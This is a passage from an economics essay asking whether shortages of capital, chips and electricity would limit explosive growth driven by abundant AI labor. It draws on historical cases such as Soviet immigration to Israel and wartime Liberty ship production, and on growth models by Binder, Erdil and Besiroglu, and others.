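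Trammell and Korinek explain how σ could rise much further. Suppose a robot can do everything a worker can but costs far more than the worker's labor is worth. Firms build none, so the possibility doesn't show up in historical data. As the economy accumulates capital, wages rise until the robot is worth buying, even if robots never improve. In one of their models, if capital earns a third of income and a robot that replaces one worker costs $1 million, this happens once the economy has more than $500,000 of capital per worker. If the robot costs $200,000, the threshold is $100,000. Beyond the threshold, each additional robot is a perfect substitute for a worker.

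This is a strong reason not to treat past estimates as a limit on how far machines can replace people. But the bottleneck objection is about the opposite case, where labor is plentiful and equipment is scarce. In Trammell and Korinek's example, robots replace workers but still need other equipment, and σ between that equipment and labor, whether human or robotic, remains one. Jerbashian's results suggest a similar division, since information technology replaced labor while traditional capital complemented it. So σ between people and AI systems could become very high while σ between labor and factories stayed low.

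Abundant labor can still replace some physical capital. If AI workers and robots staffed the other shifts, a factory that operates eight hours a day could triple its hours without buying more machines. The gain ends at 24 hours, so plants that already run continuously get none. Better design has no such fixed limit. Nordhaus calculates that the energy needed for a computer operation has fallen about ten-trillionfold since ENIAC, an early electronic computer. Economists would call this technological progress rather than substitution, but it also relieves shortages. Computing is an exceptionally favorable case because transistors can shrink and still do the same job, while houses and meals cannot.

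Many past inventions let firms reorganize production, yet most estimates of σ are still below one, which is the case against expecting a much higher σ. Substitution has also not become easier quickly. Gechert and colleagues found that estimates of σ have risen by only about 0.004 a year, and at that pace the average would take roughly 175 years to reach one. Oberfield and Raval found a decline in US manufacturing.

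## How quickly did capital catch up when labor became plentiful before?

A firm with more workers than its equipment can keep busy can use labor in place of machines, for example by adding a night shift, or it can buy more machines. The elasticity of substitution (σ) measures how well labor can replace machines, but not how long it takes to add machines. The best evidence on timing comes from countries and industries where the supply of labor changed suddenly. After immigration raised Israel's working-age population by 15 percent in the 1990s, the return on capital took until 1997 to settle back to its old level. American shipyards expanded much faster during the Second World War, but under conditions that a peacetime economy could not easily copy.

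### Soviet immigration to Israel

In late 1989 the Soviet Union began letting its Jewish citizens emigrate freely. Cohen and Hsieh (2000), in *Macroeconomic and Labor Market Impact of Russian Immigration in Israel*, count more than 710,000 arrivals in Israel by 1997. About 330,000 came in 1990 and 1991, enough to raise the working-age population by 8 percent. Cohen Goldner, Eckstein and Weiss (2015), in *The Immigration from the Former Soviet Union to Israel*, put the ten-year total at about 900,000, in a country that had about four and a half million people in 1989. The case is useful because the Soviet decision had nothing to do with the state of Israel's economy. When immigrants choose a place because it is booming, it is hard to separate the effects of the immigration from those of the boom.

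In standard growth theory, a sudden increase in labor leaves each worker with less capital. Wages fall and the return on capital rises, which attracts investment until both are back where they started. Israel broadly followed this pattern. Real wages of native Jewish men fell 5.3 percent between 1989 and 1991, after a decade in which Israeli wages had grown about 7 percent a year. The return on capital rose sharply until 1992 and was back at its 1989 level by 1997. In between, firms' yearly investment in machinery and equipment rose from 11 to 19 percent of the existing stock.

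The size of the wage effect is less certain. Cohen and Hsieh's main figure is a fall of about 20 percent in wages adjusted for productivity. Their productivity index rose about 14 percent from 1989 to 1991, and wages would normally have risen with it. Adjusted wages had fully recovered by 1997, but about half of that recovery came from an 11 percent fall in the productivity index rather than from higher pay. When Cohen and Hsieh simulated the immigration without the swings in productivity, wages fell by almost 8 percent at first and were still 1 percent below their starting level in 1998. In that simulation, the remaining gap shrank by a little over a fifth each year.

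The simulation sets σ at 1, higher than most of the better estimates. A lower σ would worsen the shortage of capital, but it would also give investors a stronger reason to end it. If labor earns 70 percent of income, an 8 percent increase in the number of workers raises the return on capital by 5.5 percent at σ = 1 and by 19 percent at σ = 0.3.

Other economists doubt that capital fell behind at all. Eckstein and Weiss (2001), in *The Integration of Immigrants from the Former Soviet Union*, found that capital per worker stayed almost constant after adjusting the number of workers for productivity. The immigrants were highly educated, but their skills came into use slowly. Of the 258,000 people with work experience who arrived between 1990 and 1993, 57,000 had been engineers, while Israel had 30,000 engineers in 1989. Yet in 1990 only 32 percent of immigrant men were working or looking for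 work, and 40 percent of those were unemployed. Most of the immigrants who found jobs that year worked in factories, on building sites or as unskilled laborers. Weiss (2000), in *High skill immigration*, concludes that this gradual entry into skilled work, together with new investment, let Israel absorb the immigrants without much effect on natives' wages or employment.

The rise in the return on capital suggests that equipment became scarce for a while, although higher productivity would have raised the return too. Immigrants also kept arriving throughout the period, so the amount of equipment firms needed kept rising. Seven years is therefore closer to an upper limit than a best estimate for an increase in labor of this size. But if Eckstein and Weiss are right, capital kept up partly because immigrants took time to put their skills to use. Copies of a trained AI system would not have to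 learn a new language or spend years finding a suitable job, so the supply of equipment could fall further behind the supply of labor.

Foreign lenders also financed much of Israel's investment. The country's current account deficit, roughly the amount it borrows from abroad each year, grew by 8 percentage points of GDP between 1989 and 1996. One country with abundant AI workers could borrow in the same way. If AI workers became abundant everywhere at once, the world would have no outside lenders and would have to supply the extra machines from its own output.

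### From 15 percent to a hundredfold

Ottaviano and Peri, economists who study how immigration affects American wages, estimated that US capital per worker closes about a tenth of its gap from trend each year. At that speed, half of a shortfall disappears in six and a half years and nine-tenths in 22 years. Capital catches up about twice as fast in Cohen and Hsieh's simulation, perhaps partly because Israeli firms could see that a large and lasting increase in labor was under way and could borrow abroad to prepare for it.

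Capital can easily match small increases in labor at either speed. Jones and Tonetti put US capital at two and a half years' output, so equipping 15 percent more workers as well as existing ones would cost about four and a half months' output. Spread over seven years, that is about 5 percent of output a year.

After a hundredfold increase in labor, capital could not catch up at the historical speeds unless automated factories made equipment far more cheaply or quickly than today's do. Closing a tenth of the gap in the first year would reduce it from a factor of 100 to a factor of 63 and would require capital to grow by 58 percent. That would cost almost one and a half times a year's output at the starting level. The extra labor would already have raised output, but by only 60 percent at σ = 0.3. New equipment would take about nine-tenths of this larger output, and replacing worn-out machines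 would take nearly all the rest, leaving almost nothing for people to consume.

### When firms change their machines instead

When labor becomes plentiful, firms sometimes install less of the machinery that would replace it. In the 1980s and 1990s, immigration increased the supply of less-skilled workers much faster in some American cities than in others. In *Immigration, Skill Mix, and Capital Skill Complementarity*, Lewis (2011) found that factories in cities where this supply grew faster installed significantly less automation machinery per unit of output. The machines replaced the least-skilled workers and complemented those with middling skills, so a factory with many less-skilled applicants had less reason to buy them.

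The change took only a few years. Lewis's earlier working paper, *Immigration, skill mix, and the choice of technique*, compares manufacturing technology surveys from 1988 and 1993. Plants in areas where less-skilled labor grew faster adopted automation more slowly than expected, and some gave up technology they already had.

This kind of adjustment would relieve part of a capital shortage, because firms with cheap AI workers could stop buying equipment that mainly saves labor and spend the money on equipment that labor cannot replace. But Lewis studied only automation machinery, which does work that people can also do.

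Lafortune, Lewis and Tessada (2019), in *People and Machines*, compared US counties that received different mixes of immigrants between 1860 and 1930. They found that manufacturing capital at first complemented both literate and illiterate workers, but illiterate workers more strongly. Around 1890, the balance began to shift toward literate workers. Whether a new supply of labor leads firms to want more or fewer machines therefore depends on the machines of the time, and this can change within a generation.

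The United States made farm labor scarcer in 1964 by ending the bracero program, which had brought Mexican workers to the country for seasonal farm jobs. The government hoped to improve pay and employment for American farm workers. If farmers had kept the same crops and methods, the loss of almost half a million braceros should have raised wages most in the states that had relied on them most. Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2018), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, found no detectable effect on the labor market.

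Farm wages grew more slowly in the states that lost workers. According to NBER's *The Effects of Excluding Low-Skill Foreign Workers*, a summary of the research, average farm wages rose about 14 percent between 1964 and 1969 both in states where braceros had done more than a fifth of seasonal work and in states where they had done 3 to 4 percent. Wages rose about 21 percent in states that had never had braceros. American seasonal workers did not move between states to fill the gap. Instead, farmers mechanized tomato, sugar beet and cotton production faster.

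The bracero case shows that firms can change their methods within about five years when one input becomes scarce. It is weaker evidence about how quickly they could adapt to a shortage of machines. Half a million seasonal jobs were a small part of the US economy, so manufacturers could supply the farm machinery without leaving other industries short of steel or engines. If all firms were short of machines, machine makers would be too, so ordering more machines would not solve the problem.

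### Liberty ships

The fastest expansion in these cases happened in American shipyards during the Second World War. From 1941 the US Maritime Commission, the government agency in charge of merchant shipping, ordered cargo vessels of one standard design, the Liberty ship, and sixteen yards delivered 2,580 of them in four years. Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, collected building times from government archives, and those for the four largest yards show how quickly production sped up.

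| Shipyard | First Liberty ship | Last Liberty ship | Fastest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calship, Los Angeles | 273 days | 48 days | 31 days |
| Richmond No. 2 | 159 days | 27 days | 25 days |
| Bethlehem-Fairfield | 244 days | 40 days | 28 days |
| Oregon | 253 days | 25 days | 20 days |

Richmond also built one ship in seven days as a publicity stunt. Labor per ship fell almost as steeply, from 1.73 million hours for Calship's first ship to 475,000 for its last.

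For decades economists treated these figures as some of the best evidence for learning by doing, the idea that workers and managers become more productive through practice. In a 1965 study, Leonard Rapping found that output rose by 11 to 34 percent each time a yard doubled the total it had ever built, with the number of workers and berths held fixed. If practice alone had cut the building times, AI workers that shared everything they learned might achieve similar gains in other industries without much new equipment.

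Thompson showed that the yards had received a lot of new equipment. Rapping had measured capital by counting berths, the places where workers assemble a hull before launching it, and the number of berths at each yard hardly changed. But spending on Calship's first 14 berths and their supporting facilities was only about a third of the yard's total investment. Later investment paid for welding equipment, larger cranes and workshops where crews could build whole sections of a ship before lifting them into place. Each ship then spent less time on a berth, so the same berths could produce many more ships. In a comparison of seven yards, the four with above-average productivity had 41 tons of crane capacity per berth, and the other three had 27.

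Two other changes made learning look more important than it was. Crews started the first ships while the yards were still under construction, and Thompson estimates that the low productivity of those early months explains perhaps half of the later improvement. Quality also fell. Yards paid welders extra for fast work and supervised them poorly. More than a tenth of the Liberty fleet developed fractures, some of them disastrous, and ships that took less labor to build were more likely to crack.

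One objection is that experience may have taught managers which equipment to buy, which would make the investment itself a product of learning. The Maritime Commission's vice-chairman told Congress something similar. Thompson replies that the big investments came straight after unexpected increases in government orders. On 16 January 1942, for example, weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor, Calship won a contract for 109 more ships and the Commission approved $2.8 million for workshops and welding facilities. The reply explains the timing of the yard's expansion better than it explains how managers knew what to buy. Thompson's 1997 working paper concluded that learning explained almost none of the improvement. The published 2001 version is more cautious and gives learning a larger role, but still attributes much of the improvement to new capital and lower quality.

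As the bottleneck objection predicts, extra labor and experience in the shipyards needed cranes and workshops to be effective. But the short lead time weakens the objection's other half, that capital takes a long time to catch up. Construction of the Calship yard began in January 1941, workers laid the first keel in May, and the yard delivered its first ship 13 and a half months after construction began. It set its speed record in June 1943, within two and a half years.

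War made this speed possible in ways that abundant labor alone would not. The government guaranteed the demand, approved the money for the yards and accepted ships that sometimes broke apart with their crews aboard. Governments took a similar financial risk when they paid for Covid-19 vaccine doses before trials had finished. Shipbuilding was also a single industry that could draw steel, machine tools and workers from the rest of the economy, whereas abundant AI labor would raise demand for equipment in every industry at once.

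## How fast could machine workers build more machines?

If abundant AI labor left every industry short of equipment, machines already in use would have to build the extra machines. Forecasters of explosive growth reply that this could still be fast, because AI workers with robots could staff the factories that make more robots and factories. Binder calculates that a fully automated economy using 2017 production methods could double its physical output about once a year. The first doubling would take several years, though, because today's economy makes few of the goods that rapid expansion needs.

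### Why so little output becomes new machines today

When output stays proportional to capital, a simple rule gives the growth rate:

growth = (reinvested share × output per unit of capital) − depreciation

Depreciation is the fraction of capital that wears out each year. Jones and Tonetti's US figures give 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.03, the 3 percent a year mentioned earlier.

Investing more would not sustain growth for long if the number of workers stayed the same. Suppose σ is one and capital earns a third of income. Doubling capital would then raise output only 26 percent, so each dollar of capital would yield about 25 cents of output a year instead of 40. Reinvesting 20 percent of output would barely replace worn-out machines, and growth would stop. Investors have little reason to build factories that nobody could staff. In Binder's account, this is why Americans consume about four-fifths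 of what they produce and spend most of their investment on replacing old capital. If that is right, capital is scarce partly because workers are scarce, and past investment rates are a poor guide to what would happen once labor was abundant.

AI workers with robots would stop the yield on capital from falling, because the workforce could grow as fast as the machines. If the economy then reinvested 80 percent of its output, it would grow at a continuous rate of 27 percent a year and double in about 2.6 years. If output per unit of capital also rose from 0.4 to 1, the economy would double in about 11 months.

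A yield of 1 is more plausible than it looks, because much of today's capital is housing, shops and offices, which an economy devoted to making machines would hardly need, and many factories stand idle at night. Reinvesting 80 percent of output is a bigger departure from experience. Some East Asian countries have reached a savings rate of 40 percent, and at that rate the doubling time would be two years.

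### A workforce that investment can buy

Erdil and Besiroglu built a model in which savers can buy either ordinary capital or AI workers, which cost c dollars each. Output is A × L^0.7 × K^0.3, where L counts people and AI workers together and K is capital. Investment expands both inputs, so capital, labor and output eventually grow at the same rate. If s is the share of output saved and little capital wears out, that rate is proportional to s/c^0.7. With the $15,000 worker and the savings rate of one-fifth described earlier, growth is right at the 30 percent threshold. If a worker cost $150,000, growth would be about 6 percent.

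The elasticity of substitution (σ) matters much less in such an economy. A low σ limits growth when one input stays fixed while the other multiplies. When the economy can produce both inputs, it can build them in whatever proportion production requires, even if neither can replace the other at all. The objection then depends on how quickly the economy can build capital.

When Erdil and Besiroglu modeled investments as taking several years to become useful, predicted growth fell only slightly. They concluded that capital would block explosive growth only if investment adjusted much more slowly than the rest of the economy grew. They cited China as a precedent. Its economy sustained growth of around 10 percent a year and reached about 15 percent at its fastest, half the rate that explosive growth requires. But China was catching up with richer countries and could buy their machines and copy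 their methods, which the world as a whole could not do if every country expanded at once.

They also made a cruder estimate from history. Economic growth has sped up roughly thirtyfold since the agricultural era, and one new limit, slow population growth, appeared along the way. Projecting that record forward gives a 40 percent chance that another limit appears before growth speeds up tenfold. They think the chance that such a limit blocks explosive growth is substantially smaller, because the switch from human to AI workers could still produce explosive growth for some time. They also estimate that land and energy leave room for output to grow about a hundredfold.

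Other models with the same basic mechanism give lower figures. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) cites a baseline scenario by the economists Korinek and Suh in which growth settles at 18 percent a year once capital can do everything labor does. Output would then double about every four years, which is extremely fast but not explosive as defined here.

### Counting what 402 industries need

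The models so far treat capital as a single pool, so they cannot show a shortage of any particular machine. Binder's calculation partly addresses this by using input-output tables, in which the US government records what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to project American steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points.

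Suppose a single industry makes its own equipment and needs 75 cents of it for each dollar of yearly output. Producing that dollar uses up 50 cents of materials and energy and wears out 5 cents of equipment. The remaining 45 cents can go into new equipment, so the industry can grow at a rate of 0.45/0.75, or 60 percent a year. With hundreds of industries, each must also grow fast enough to supply the others. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the mix of industries that lets the whole system grow fastest.

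Binder applied this to the 2017 tables, which cover 402 industries, and replaced wages with the cost of robots and computing. Robots come out cheap, since a $30,000 robot that replaces $30-an-hour labor around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks. Binder's technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, uses a 398-industry version of the tables and adds further obstacles one at a time.

| Assumption, added to those above it | Doubling time at today's operating hours | Doubling time with plants running day and night |
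|---|---|---|
| Labor is free | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computing cost money | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Mining and energy become costlier | 1.4 years | 1.0 year |
| New capital takes time to come into use | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

According to Binder's shorter essay, an economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months. The last row of the table gives a longer doubling time because it also includes delays and costlier resources. Similar calculations for other rich countries gave doubling times from one year in France to 1.8 years in Germany. They excluded Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose data looked unreliable.

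The tables assume that every industry needs its inputs in fixed proportions, so σ is zero. Binder therefore gets annual doubling even under the substitution assumption least favorable to growth. Anyone who thinks a shortage of capital would keep growth slow has to identify an industry that could not expand in step with the others, or explain why investors would not pay for the expansion.

The relevant shortage may not show up in the tables. They list purchases for hundreds of industries, but the capital data cover only about 70 broader groups, and Binder gives each detailed industry the average of its group. That average could obscure a specialized machine that is slow to make. When readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested that chip production might be the binding constraint, Binder doubted it but accepted that the tables could miss a bottleneck inside a larger sector. In the fourth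 part of the series, Binder says that chips and robots, with their long supply chains, might limit growth more than energy does.

The estimate is also more sensitive to the price of AI labor than the essay suggests. The essay says a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would make no significant difference, but in the technical series, the doubling time at today's operating hours rises from 1.2 to 2.1 years if robots are ten times as expensive and AI workers need ten times as much computing. Growth would still be explosive if the economy reinvested everything, but would fall below the threshold if it reinvested half.

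### What waiting costs

Money tied up in a half-built factory produces nothing, and this delay costs more when the rest of the economy is growing faster. Builders add materials gradually, so the average delay is about half the construction time. Binder finds that if buildings took four years to complete and equipment was ready within weeks, an economy running its plants day and night would still double in about a year and a half.

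Delays matter more as machines improve. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a formula for a simple economy in which all capital takes the same time to come into use:

g = a × e^(−gτ)

Here g is the growth rate, a is what growth would be without any delay, and τ is the delay in years. If a is 0.8 and the delay is one year, growth falls from 80 to 49 percent, and the doubling time rises from about 10 months to 17. If the machines were ten times more productive, growth would be 800 percent without the delay but only about 160 percent with it, a little over three times the earlier 49 percent. Better designs from AI workers would therefore raise growth much less than they raised productivity, unless builders also worked faster.

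Binder expects robot crews to do so, and assumes that regulators cause no delay. The lags in that part of the series also leave out queueing time, such as the backlogs of several years for transformers and turbines, because suppliers could clear those by expanding. Leaving out queues is reasonable for an economy that has been growing in balance for years, but not for the first years, when everyone would be ordering the same equipment.

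In the same part of the series, Binder also allows for firms changing their methods. Automated plants would not need offices or drivers' cabs, and they could use cheaper machines that wear out sooner. They could go back to older methods that used more labor and less equipment. In the historical tables, the maximum growth rate with free labor was more than twice as high in 1947 as in 2017, because American industry has since replaced workers with machines. With these changes, Binder's central estimate is a doubling time of four to eight months. The inputs to this estimate are less certain than the original figure, but the 1947 tables are good evidence that plentiful labor can replace some capital, because firms produced goods that way then.

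### The first doubling is the slowest

An annual doubling requires a very different mix of industries. Machinery makers produce about 1 percent of US output today and would produce 17 percent in the fastest-growing mix. Construction would rise from 5 to almost 20 percent. In Binder's model, scrapping existing buildings and equipment and reusing the parts saved a few months at most, because people still needed most of the capital and much of the rest was housing.

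In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder simulated the transition and tracked energy production, the essential industry that was slowest to expand. Energy production doubled in 2.4 years with plants running day and night and no construction lags. With an average lag of half a year and half of output saved, the first doubling took 4.3 years and the second another 2.3, or average growth of about 17 percent a year and then 35 percent. By this measure, growth becomes explosive only after the first four years, even though AI has automated all work from the start.

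This simulation optimistically assumes a planner who always knows which industry to expand next. Real investors would compete for the same scarce machine tools and construction crews, and Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first. More money would not necessarily speed up the transition. In the simulation, saving more than about 70 percent of output made it no faster, because the industries that make capital goods could not expand any faster. The bottleneck objection is therefore correct for the first few years, even in the model that critics of the objection rely on.

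### Three stages and the doubling time of robots

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimate similar speeds using a different method in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a Forethought paper they describe as a rough research note. They divide the expansion into three stages. At first, AI systems direct human workers, for example by watching through a phone camera and giving advice. Robots then take over physical work and build more robots. Eventually, very small machines might copy themselves within days or weeks, an estimate Davidson and Hadshar base on how quickly fruit flies and rats breed.

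They expect the first stage to raise physical output about tenfold, by doubling what each worker produces, tripling the productivity of firms and doubling the number of manual workers. This looks much too high. In the earlier example with σ at 0.3, doubling the physical workforce without adding equipment raised output by only about a quarter. The threefold gain for firms assumes that average firms can match the best. Binder finds from US data that the best manufacturing plants get about 50 percent more output from their inputs than the average plant, and attributes only a third of the differences between plants to things that AI could improve, such as management.

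For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots could initially double in about a year. One method compares the value of what factories produce with what the factories cost. US manufacturing produces about half the value of its own capital each year, so it would need about two years to reproduce itself, but they expect better management by AI to shorten this to a year or less. The other method starts with a $100,000 robot that does $240,000 worth of work a year and so pays for itself in five months. Including the cost of building new factories quickly, instead of renting space in existing ones, lengthens this to between one and two years, and cheap cognitive labor brings it back to about one.

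These results do not independently confirm Binder's. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the factory method, and Binder thanks Davidson for comments on the series. Davidson and Hadshar also hedge their headline figure, saying elsewhere in the note that the initial doubling time is probably a few years. The most recent doubling of the world's robot stock took six years.

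### How fast companies make robots now

Denain and Rivière (2026) collected robot production figures for Epoch AI in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* Yearly production across all types of robot doubles about every three years, but the pace varies enormously by type.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time of yearly production |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
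| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

Neither extreme is a good forecast, because both figures reflect demand for robots that cannot yet do most manual work. Humanoid production is growing from almost nothing, and most buyers want the machines for research or publicity. Robotic arms have been on sale for decades and mostly do fixed, repetitive jobs. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate published in Asterisk, Ajeya Cotra suggests that humanoids are not very useful today mainly because of their limited intelligence, not their bodies. If she is right, demand could jump as soon as the software improves.

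To estimate what would happen then, Denain and Rivière looked at wartime production. American output of fighter planes was growing by a quarter each year before the Second World War effort and nearly tripled each year during it. Synthetic rubber took four years to become a large industry, even with government money. Across the most comparable cases, the yearly growth multiple rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2, so output that had been growing 25 percent a year would instead grow 75 to 175 percent a year. For established kinds of robot, this implies a doubling time of 10 to 16 months.

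Building factories would delay the start. A new one takes six to nine months in China if cost is no constraint and usually two years or more in the West, although Western carmakers can convert an existing plant in six to ten months. The parts in shortest supply are precision reducers, gearboxes that turn a motor's speed into the force needed to move a joint. A typical humanoid needs six of one kind and four of another, and the world makes about three million of the first and two million of the second each year. If all of them went into humanoids, they would be enough for 500,000 robots, about 30 times the number made in 2025. Making reducers does not require the clean rooms or extreme precision of chip-making, and Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could raise production 10- to 30-fold by 2030.

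Denain and Rivière consider 5 to 10 million humanoids a year plausible by the end of 2030 if demand surged at the end of 2027. Binder assumes that a robot working day and night replaces about four full-time workers. At that rate, 10 million robots could do the work of 40 million people, or about a quarter of the US labor force. Denain and Rivière assume that people, not robots, run the factories, so expansion after the first few years could be faster than their figures imply.

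Their evidence makes it believable that the number of robots could double every year after a slow start, but it is much weaker support for the whole economy doubling every year. Robot makers could take parts and workers from larger industries, as the wartime shipyards did. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, robot manufacturing is only 1.4 percent of output, and expanding the power plants, steelworks and machine tool factories it depends on takes longer.

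### Do returns have to be exactly constant?

All these forecasts assume that doubling the number of machines and workers roughly doubles output. Samuel Hammond objected to this in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), a reply to Erdil and Besiroglu. If output is proportional to K^α, where K includes AI workers, growth continues at a constant rate only when α is exactly one. Growth from accumulation eventually fades if α is even slightly smaller, and accelerates without limit if α is larger. Hammond called explosive growth a trivial consequence of choosing a value on this knife edge.

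The mathematics is correct, but growth can take a long time to slow. Take an economy that reinvests 80 percent of output, starts with a yield of 1 and loses 5 percent of its capital a year. With α at 0.95, output at first grows 71 percent a year, and it still grows 56 percent a year after capital has increased a hundredfold. With α at 0.8, growth drops from 60 to 21 percent over the same range. Slightly diminishing returns therefore still allow decades' worth of ordinary growth at explosive rates, but strongly diminishing returns could end explosive growth early.

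How far α falls below one depends mainly on inputs that investment cannot expand. If land and natural resources earn 5 percent of income and σ between them and everything else is one, α is 0.95. If σ is 0.5 instead, α shrinks as the economy grows, and output approaches the 20-fold ceiling described earlier. The strength of Hammond's objection therefore depends on how strong the case is that some fixed input is hard to replace.

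Erdil and Besiroglu separately argue that a larger economy also does more research. Using an estimate by Bloom and colleagues, they calculate that doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about 25 percent. An α of 0.68 would then be enough, because doubling machines and workers would raise output by 60 percent, and the extra research would raise it by a further 25 percent, doubling it overall. Hammond expects the payoff from research to shrink toward zero without a major breakthrough, and points out that the same study found ideas getting harder to find. The 25 percent estimate already includes that trend, but nobody knows whether it would hold for far more research than the data cover.

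Hammond also doubts that anyone would buy so much output. People eventually have enough of any one good, and if owners of capital spent all their income on more capital, production would outrun consumption and profits would collapse. Binder replies that firms and countries would reinvest heavily to keep up with rivals, and that consumption could double every 20 months even if half of output went into expansion. Raising everyone in the world to the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so demand could absorb at least three doublings. The input-output tables can be used to estimate how fast factories could expand, but not whether people would choose to invest that much. Vasco Grilo similarly wrote, when sharing Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is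 possible but provides very little information about how likely it is.

### If people must still do one task in twenty

Full automation is the most demanding assumption in Binder's calculation. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models the tasks done by machines and by people as complements, so extra capital cannot raise output beyond a fixed limit while some tasks still need people. Binder accepts that a few tasks may not be automated but argues that they would matter little at first. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move into it, and production could grow 20-fold before it needed more people.

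Even with no substitution between tasks, output could rise 20-fold, because 20 times as many people would be doing the one task that limits it. With some substitution, the limit is higher: Erdil and Besiroglu's formula gives about 72-fold at an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.3 and 400-fold at 0.5, if automated tasks cost nothing and people are equally skilled at every task.

The assumption of equal skill is doubtful. If only a fraction m of the freed workers can do the remaining task, and each task originally employed the same number of people, production can grow by a factor of 1 + 19m. That is 20 when everyone can switch, but only 2.9 when one in ten can. If the last task is adjusting chip-making machines and nobody new can learn it in time, production cannot grow without more people who already know how to do it. Binder is right that tasks such as babysitting would not limit the production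 of machines, but electrical work in old buildings might, and few office workers could do it without training.

The difference determines how long engineers would have to automate the last tasks. In Binder's fastest transition, energy production would reach a limit of 2.9 times its starting level in about three years. It reaches eight times that level in about five years and would reach 20 times in about six. Binder expects AI workers to have solved the remaining problems by the time production has grown 20-fold.

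*Data-Driven Automation* models an economy in which growth produces more data, the data let firms automate more tasks, and output grows without limit, even though capital and labor are complements at any given level of automation. This result assumes that enough data would eventually let firms automate every task. If some task cannot be automated because it is rare, differs in each case or is legally reserved for a person, more data would not remove the limit on output.

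## Can chips, electricity and raw materials keep pace?

Physical capital also limits the number of AI workers, because every running copy needs chips and electricity. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. But AI companies achieved this partly by outbidding other industries for scarce factory space, which would not work if every industry were expanding at once. These companies now face delays ranging from about two years for a transformer to about five for a gas turbine, which suggests that an economy-wide expansion would begin with similar waits. Land and minerals are a different kind of limit, because investment cannot create more of them.

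### How many AI workers could the chips run?

In 2023 Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the world's computers could run at most 100 million AI workers, fewer than the 165 million people in the US labor force. The stock of specialized AI chips has grown greatly since then, and by January 2026 it had passed the equivalent of 15 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Those chips needed more than 10 gigawatts of power, about twice what New York City uses.

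If Erdil and Besiroglu's guess about how much computation the human brain performs is right, an H100 running at 40 percent of its top speed could support about 1.6 AI workers. The January stock could then run 24 million of them. Working day and night, they could put in as many hours as about 100 million full-time employees. If the brain performs ten times as much computation as guessed, the equivalent would be about 10 million employees.

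Adding AI workers equal to a hundred times the US labor force would take about 170 times as many chips as existed in January. If the stock of chips grew 2.5-fold a year, it would reach that size in about five and a half years. If those chips were only as efficient as the ones in use in January, they would need nearly half of the electricity the world is likely to use in 2030. But Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that leading chips become about 40 percent more energy-efficient each year, and if that continued, the share would be about 7 percent. If such AI workers arrive later, more chips will already exist to run them.

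The number of AI workers could also grow faster than raw computing power. Running an AI agent depends on memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. Taking all three into account, Epoch AI found that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold. But growth in new computing capacity has slowed from about sixfold in 2023, and Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, though it isn't statistically significant.

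### A shortage that keeps moving

Manufacturers make an AI chip by combining a processor with high-bandwidth memory, which is fast and expensive, in a step called advanced packaging. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, traces recent shortages in *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026). Packaging was a binding constraint in 2023. Manufacturers expanded it, and in 2024 and 2025 the most common constraint was electricity for data centers. In 2026 it became the production of processors and memory. New computing capacity still more than doubled each year, so the need to relieve one constraint after another did not in itself prevent explosive growth in this industry.

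The current shortage may be harder to relieve. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes roughly 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips. Its busiest advanced production lines went from about 70 percent of capacity in early 2025 to 100 percent or more by the end of the year, partly because the company postponed maintenance. A new factory takes two to four years to build, sometimes longer. TSMC has already sold all the future output of an Arizona factory it has not begun to build.

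Memory is just as scarce. Each new generation of AI chip needs more high-bandwidth memory, and a gigabyte of it takes three to four times as much factory capacity to make as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. Some memory prices rose more than 600 percent in 2025. The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027 (*The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*). The head of SK Hynix, one of the three main producers, has said it could continue until 2030.

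Chips are scarce partly because construction is slow and partly because manufacturers have been cautious about investing. CNAS points out that TSMC and the big memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, even though ChatGPT had already set off the AI boom. The memory makers were losing money after chip manufacturers had overbuilt in response to inflated demand following the pandemic. Earlier gluts had bankrupted many memory companies, reducing the number of significant producers from more than 20 in the 1990s to three. TSMC's chief executive has also admitted to being nervous about whether the demand for AI is real. If these companies had trusted the demand in 2023, some of the missing factories would probably be open now. Abundant labor would not remove this caution, but guaranteed orders might, as they did for the wartime shipyards. One shortage can also lead to another.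 A company that expects to run out of power orders fewer chips, which gives chip makers less reason to expand.

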